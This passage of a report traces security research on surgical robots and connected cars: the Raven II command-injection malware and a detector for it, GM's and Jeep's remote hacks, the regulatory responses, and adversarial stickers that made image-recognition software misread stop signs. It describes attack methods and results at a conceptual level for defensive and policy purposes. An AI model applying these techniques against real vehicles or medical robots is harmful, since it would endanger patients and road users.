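Protecting the network does not help if an attacker has already reached the robot's own computer, which Bonaci's group had considered unlikely. In *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (2016), Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues instead assumed that an attacker had entered through a hospital's network and installed malicious software on a Raven II.

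The robot's software checks each motor command against fixed limits before sending it to the hardware. The malicious software altered commands after this check, and only while the surgeon was operating the arms. The altered commands had the correct format, and encryption between the surgeon and the robot would not have revealed them. In tests on the real robot, they made the arms jump a few millimeters within a few milliseconds.

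Alemzadeh and colleagues built a detector that uses a mathematical model of the robot's motors and joints to predict where a command would move the tool. The detector can block the command or stop the robot if the tool would jump by more than a millimeter within one or two milliseconds, a limit based on advice from surgeons. The model covers only the three joints that mainly determine the tool's position, so that it can keep up with the robot's control cycle. Each prediction takes about 0.011 milliseconds.

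The researchers reported that the new detector was 90 percent accurate on average, based mostly on more than 3,000 simulated runs. The robot's existing checks were about 88 percent accurate but missed far more attacks. When the attacker altered the surgeon's inputs, the new detector caught 90 percent of harmful cases and the existing checks caught 53 percent. For altered motor commands, the figures were 99.8 and 81 percent. The new detector could act before the arm moved, whereas the existing checks often responded only after it had jumped.

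Its weakness was a false alarm rate of about 12 percent, compared with 8 and 5 percent for the existing checks in the two scenarios. A surgeon could not work with a robot that often stopped for no reason, and these stops would themselves disrupt surgery, as an attacker might intend. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) addresses this problem by examining how small a deviation of the tool a detector can catch while keeping false alarms at a rate acceptable in surgery. That is more useful to a surgeon than average accuracy, which depends on the mixture of attacks in the test.

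### Remote surgery in 2026

*Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery* (Fong, Raptis and colleagues, 2026) reports that surgeons have performed more than 500 remote robotic operations on people and that China has approved a system for remote surgery. In October 2026, a surgeon in Florida removed the prostate of a patient 35 miles away, the first such operation between two US hospitals, according to ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026). The operation was part of an FDA-authorized study that had already included nearly a dozen procedures between Orlando and Luanda, Angola.

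*Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the first randomized trial of remote surgery, provides the best clinical evidence. The trial assigned 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals to remote or local robotic surgery on the prostate or kidney. All 32 remote operations that went ahead succeeded, as did 30 of the 31 local ones. The one failure occurred when a crushed cable postponed an operation. The trial was small, and the surgical teams judged success themselves, but it supports the conclusion that remote surgery was not substantially less reliable than local surgery under these conditions.

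Those conditions were much better than the ones the Washington group had in mind. The hospitals used dedicated lines with a backup, and round-trip signal times averaged 20 to 47.5 milliseconds over distances of 1,000 to 2,800 kilometers. Nobody attacked the network, so the trial tested how well the system works over long distances but not its security.

Telesurgery may not continue to rely mainly on dedicated lines. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) reports that recent studies have moved to commercial 5G and fiber networks because private lines cost too much to use widely and do not reach many rural areas. This brings real operations closer to the shared networks of the 2015 experiments. The paper also examines whether subtle changes to the video could mislead software that has learned to perform surgery, a version of the feedback attack that the Raven II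 studies left untested.

Professional guidance now recommends more protection than Bonaci's group thought practical. Fong's panel of experts voted unanimously for end-to-end encryption of all data, including video, and 97 percent backed authentication of the devices, people and locations involved in each operation. The panel also called for a backup network and a total delay below 300 milliseconds, ideally below 200. *Expert Consensus‐Based Technical Guidelines for Remote Robotic‐Assisted Surgery and Procedures* also requires encryption throughout and requires the parts of the system to authenticate each other.

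A Japanese experiment suggests that the old worry about encrypting video no longer holds on a good connection. In *Impact of data compression and security devices on telesurgery systems*, Morohashi, Hakamada and colleagues (2025) had surgeons operate on artificial organs from 30 kilometers away. Encryption changed the required capacity by about 5 megabits per second and added no delay. Devices that monitored the network for attacks added at most 2 milliseconds.

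These monitoring devices detected a simulated scan of the network but failed to recognize some of the robot's own traffic, probably because its manufacturer uses a proprietary message format. A general-purpose monitor may therefore miss the kind of forged command that stopped the Raven II. The researchers did not test attacks that take over the robot or flood the network with traffic, and the result may not apply to a weak satellite link.

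For now, attacks on hospitals' wider computer systems may be a greater threat than attacks on the robots themselves. In *Cybersecurity is imperative in robotic arthroplasty*, Bagaria, Vaishya and colleagues (2026) rate the direct threat during robotic joint replacement as low, but they cite a 2026 cyberattack as evidence that such incidents can disrupt the service.

The strongest protection against a blocked or flooded connection is another surgeon near the patient. In the Chinese trial, a local surgeon could take over at a second console in the operating room, and in Florida a qualified surgeon stood by. Fong's panel recommends that a surgeon who can complete the procedure or control bleeding be on site, and be in the operating room during critical parts of high-risk cases. Battlefields and disaster areas may have no such surgeon.

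## What manufacturers, regulators and the Tech Policy Lab did with the findings

Kohno and Savage's group privately told the carmaker and federal regulators about the flaws and did not name the carmaker in either paper. It was later identified as General Motors (GM). The University of Washington's *They were very unsure what to do with us* (2021) identifies the cars as Chevrolet Impalas.

### General Motors' repair

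GM took about five years to fix the flaw in OnStar, its telematics system, which left millions of vehicles open to the attack. The five-year estimate comes from a September 2015 Wired article, which the university summarized in *UW CSE's and UCSD's original car hack "far ahead of its time"* (2015). Business Insider's *It took GM 5 years to fix a vulnerability* adds that the complete fix went out in late 2014, after earlier attempts had left some vehicles exposed. Counted from 2010, that is between four and five years.

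The accounts are not independent. Fortune (2016) credits Wired for the five-year figure, and Business Insider uses the same remark by Koscher as Wired. They are good evidence that GM's repair was slow, but they do not show what the company tried each year.

Wired attributed the delay partly to the attack being far ahead of its time. The University of Washington blamed an unprepared industry more than negligence, though Koscher said an earlier patch would have been better. Private disclosure probably also contributed. It kept the flaw from criminals, but GM's customers didn't know their cars were vulnerable, so they couldn't press for a repair.

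By 2015, GM had appointed a senior cybersecurity officer. Savage praised Tesla for giving its own officer the power to make changes and said some other carmakers had moved more slowly (Krisher, 2015, *Automakers trying to prevent hackers from commandeering cars*).

### The National Academies committee

Kohno and Savage briefed the National Academies committee on vehicle electronics on March 4, 2011. The National Research Council published the committee's report, *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*, in 2012. The report is the clearest documented link between the car experiments and US policy. In it, the committee described the experiments at length, cited both papers and listed cybersecurity among the new risks of connected electronics.

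The committee also had an example from outside the laboratory. In early 2010, a former car dealership employee allegedly got into the system the dealership used to locate and disable cars whose buyers stopped paying. In about 100 cars, the horn sounded and the starter stopped working, which stranded many owners. The system was an add-on and did not control the brakes, so the incident showed that someone would attack cars remotely but not that criminals could do what the researchers had done.

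The National Research Council committee made six recommendations to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator: closer work with industry on standards, a technical advisory panel, better defect investigation, crash data recorders, research on how drivers use new controls, and a long-term strategy. None dealt specifically with cybersecurity, but the committee included it in a list of possible research topics. It suggested studying more robust code and authenticated software updates, both of which Kohno and Savage's group had proposed. It also suggested isolating safety-critical components, which the group had rejected as impractical.

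The committee's assignment helps explain this. NHTSA had requested the study because drivers complained that Toyota cars accelerated by themselves, and NASA engineers had found no electronic fault that plausibly explained the complaints. According to the National Research Council, the main concern was whether NHTSA could investigate accidental faults in complex electronics.

The committee also saw no justification yet for regulating cars as strictly as aircraft. NHTSA sets performance requirements for cars but lets manufacturers decide how to test their software, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration reviews how an aircraft maker assures safety before it approves a new design.

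### The Jeep attack as a rival explanation

In July 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could control a Jeep Cherokee in St. Louis from Pittsburgh, using the car's cellular connection. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, the first recall to patch a cybersecurity problem. Jeep owners got a repair almost at once, whereas owners of GM cars had waited more than four years for one.

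The Jeep's radio chip was isolated from the critical computers, and Miller and Valasek spent three months of their roughly year-long project getting from that chip to another that could reach those computers. Krisher reports that carmakers had closed some access points after 2010 and tried to separate entertainment systems from steering and brakes, but had added new connections every model year. Miller thought cars were no more secure than before.

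Press coverage made the Jeep attack look like a bigger advance than it was. By 2011 the university researchers could break into a car by telephone from any distance as well as from nearby, although Krisher wrote that they had worked near the car. Unlike them, Miller and Valasek named the vehicle and demonstrated the attack in public, which made the danger hard for the manufacturer to ignore.

Soon after the Jeep attack, carmakers set up a group to share information about threats. Two senators were already promoting a bill to make manufacturers isolate critical computers, but Congress never passed it. In 2016, the FBI's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits* warned drivers about remote attacks, citing demonstrations reported in and after July 2015. The same year, *Vehicle Cybersecurity*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, urged the Department of Transportation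 to define its role in responding to a real attack.

The researchers' own institutions give the earlier work more credit. In UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Win Test of Time Award*, Savage said that no carmaker had treated security as critical before the 2010 paper and that this changed "remarkably quickly as a result of our work". According to Oberlin College's *Computer Science Professor Stephen Checkoway Receives Golden Goose Award*, SAE, the automotive engineers' standards body, quickly issued the first cybersecurity standards for cars. But SAE's first guidebook on the subject appeared in January 2016, six months after the Jeep attack, although work on it presumably started earlier.

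Award notices are weak evidence of influence, but the Jeep attack cannot explain earlier events. The National Academies report and a Pentagon research program on hacking-resistant machines both date from 2012, and GM finished its repair in 2014. The two explanations also overlap, because Miller and Valasek had built on the university papers in their research before the Jeep attack. Most plausibly, the 2010 and 2011 studies persuaded specialists, and the Jeep attack then put public pressure on companies and regulators.

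### Rules for cars and medical devices

NHTSA has so far relied mainly on voluntary guidance. In 2015 Mark Rosekind, then its head, urged carmakers to set their own standards and avoid regulation. The agency issued its first cybersecurity best practices in October 2016 and revised them in 2022. Some of the advice closely fits the 2010 findings. For example, it says that a diagnostic command that disables the brakes should work only at low speed. But by 2016 NHTSA could have learned this from several groups' work, so the resemblance does not show that the guidance came from Kohno and Savage's papers.

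The Center for Auto Safety (2021), a consumer group, criticized a draft of the revision for relying exclusively on voluntary industry standards. It also said NHTSA had ignored decades of cybersecurity guidance from the aviation regulator. Nine years earlier, the National Academies committee had compared the two agencies and seen no need to bring NHTSA's methods closer to the aviation regulator's.

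UN Regulation 155 is much stricter. It came into force in 2021, and in the European Union it has applied to all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer must show an approval authority that it manages cybersecurity from a car's design until after its sale. It must assess the risks to each type of vehicle, address them, watch for new attacks and report on them at least once a year. The authority can refuse approval, and the manufacturer cannot sell the car without it. The United States does not take part in this approval system, but American carmakers must comply to sell cars in Europe.

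The regulation covers many of the routes the group used in 2011, including wireless connections, software updates and diagnostic access. It also holds manufacturers responsible for their suppliers, to whom Checkoway and colleagues had traced much of the problem. Its list of threats includes attacks on carmakers' servers. These provisions support the researchers' diagnosis, but they don't show that the research influenced the regulation, which is a legal text that cites no research papers and came a decade after the experiments and five years after the Jeep attack.

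For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has binding powers that NHTSA has not used for cars. Under a law in effect since March 2023, a company seeking approval for a device that contains software and can connect to the internet must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, show that it has processes for keeping the device secure, and list the device's software components. The Tech Policy Lab's reports do not connect these requirements to the Raven II experiments. The Lab lists the 2015 robot paper among its publications and describes the paper's aim as raising awareness, whereas it claims effects on legislation for some of its other work. The paper is also unlikely to have played a decisive role because the FDA had already issued its first guidance on cybersecurity in device applications in 2014. The 2008 defibrillator study is a more likely influence,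 because it concerned a device already implanted in patients.

### The Tech Policy Lab

The Tech Policy Lab opened in September 2013, more than two years after the second car study. Its three equal co-directors were Kohno from computer science, Batya Friedman from information science and Ryan Calo from law. Aylin Caliskan, also from information science, joined them in 2024. The lab puts people from these fields on the same project so that a lawyer can question a technical assumption before the work is finished.

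The robot research is a documented part of the Tech Policy Lab's history. Howard Chizeck was a faculty associate, and the lab lists Tamara Bonaci among its alumni. The lab's ten-year report mentions the car research only as the reason a director won an award, which is unsurprising because that work predates the lab. Karl Koscher later worked at the lab as a research scientist, but that shows only that the car research and the lab had people in common.

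The influence of Kohno's method is easier to trace. In 2013, he, Friedman and Tamara Denning produced the Security Cards, which help designers build a threat model by prompting them to think about an attacker's motives, resources and methods, and about the harm to people. Kohno's group also built threat models at the start of its experiments. According to the Tech Policy Lab's *Annual Report* (2017), Calo told a Senate committee in 2016 that developers of augmented reality should use threat modeling and that researchers needed to be able to look for security flaws without legal trouble. Kohno may well have shaped that advice, but the lab does not say so. It based the testimony on its study of augmented reality.

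*Driverless Seattle*, published in 2017, is the Tech Policy Lab's main report on cars, so it is a test of how much the security findings had influenced the lab's own work. It advises cities on traffic planning, roads, lost parking revenue, insurance, policing and fairness. It mentions security twice in passing, noting that stores of vehicle data could attract thieves and attackers, and that the possibility of cyberattacks will lead insurers to offer new products. It makes no recommendation about either.

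The omission matters most in the section on policing, where the writers suggest that Seattle look into a "kill switch" for officers to stop automated cars but do not ask who else might use it. The Raven II experiments had shown two years earlier that an attacker could turn a robot's emergency stop against its operator. A remote stop for cars would need protection from similar misuse.

The report lists none of Kohno's or Savage's papers in its bibliography, and its eight listed contributors include Calo but not Kohno. The report's subject partly explains these omissions, since cities have little say over how manufacturers secure their cars. But a city can decide what data it collects and what police equipment it buys. Seattle's transportation director called the report a "solid foundation" for policy, and the lab presented it at the state legislature, so it reached officials who might have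 used the security advice it lacked.

Other work at the lab dealt more directly with security in autonomous systems. The Tech Policy Lab's *Looking Back Moving Forward* (2019) lists adversarial machine learning, the study of how to mislead software that has learned from examples, as one of its main technical subjects. The lab's researchers advised IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, and the JASONs, an independent group of scientists who advise the government. The lab does not report what either did with the advice. Its plans for the years after 2024 focus on bias in AI, prison technology, satellite privacy and the physical impacts of computing, and do not include the security of vehicles or robots.

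### From breaking in to deceiving sensors

In the car and robot attacks, the machine accepted a false message or ran an attacker's code, and authentication would have stopped many of these attacks. A self-driving car also acts on what its cameras see, which an attacker can change without sending the car any message. The software then misinterprets the scene, even though the camera works correctly and every message inside the car is genuine. The Raven II researchers had described a similar attack using false video.

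In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Kohno and eight colleagues tested whether small changes to a road sign would mislead image-recognition software from different distances and angles. Earlier work had mostly altered digital images, where the attacker controls every pixel. On a road, the lighting and viewpoint keep changing, and the attacker can alter only the sign.

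The researchers used photographs taken under varied conditions to compute a pattern that would keep working as the view changed. They then put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The software classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all the laboratory images and in 84.8 percent of the video frames from a moving car.

The team had trained this software itself and gave it images already cropped to the sign. A real car must first find the sign in the scene. In a second paper that year, the group tested software that does this, and it failed to detect a stop sign with stickers on it in 63.5 percent of outdoor video frames. Neither experiment involved a car's own driving system, so neither showed that a car would run the stop sign.

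Later research suggests the threat is real but less uniform than it first appeared. Qi Alfred Chen's group at the University of California, Irvine tested published attacks on the sign recognition in commercial cars. Some worked every time on a particular function, but overall they succeeded much less often than academic tests had suggested, partly because many cars keep detected signs in memory, so an attacker has to mislead the software for longer.

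In *How Risky Are Cyber Security Threats Against Autonomous Vehicles?*, Chakraborty and Chen (2024) compared ways of deceiving a vehicle's sensors, scoring each on how easy it is to set up, how hard it is to notice and how much it costs. Printed images, patches and camouflage stickers scored as the highest risks. Laser attacks can be very effective but need about $10,000 of equipment, which passers-by might notice. The scores indicate which attacks are easiest to attempt but don't measure how often each would succeed against a car in traffic.

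### Whether deception counts as hacking

In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), Calo, Kohno and three colleagues examined how the law would apply to such attacks. Their test case was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal anti-hacking law in the United States. The act mostly punishes people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. The 2011 car attacks would fit that description if a criminal carried them out, because the attacker runs code on someone else's computer. But a person who puts stickers on a stop sign never enters the car's computer, so the act may not apply.

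Another part of the act covers anyone who intentionally damages a computer without authorization by knowingly transmitting information or code. "Damage" includes impairing the integrity of a system or its data. A prosecutor could argue that the altered sign transmits information to the camera and impairs the car's decision-making. But on that reading, the law might also cover someone who wears makeup to confuse a facial recognition camera, which few people would call hacking.

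If the act does not treat deceiving a machine as hacking, it may not deter people who do it, and companies may feel less pressure to build systems that resist deception. If it does, researchers who test those systems could face prosecution or lawsuits, and the flaws might stay hidden until a criminal found them. Kohno and two of his co-authors on the legal paper had a stake in the answer, because they had also worked on the road-sign study.

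Someone who alters a stop sign and causes a crash could face charges for tampering with the sign or injuring people, even if anti-hacking law doesn't cover the act. The uncertainty about that law matters more when nobody damages property, such as when an attacker projects an image or wears a misleading pattern.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. That makes the act's access provisions an even poorer fit for deception, but the case did not concern the provision on damage. In 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the act for good-faith security research, though the policy does not prevent companies from suing researchers.
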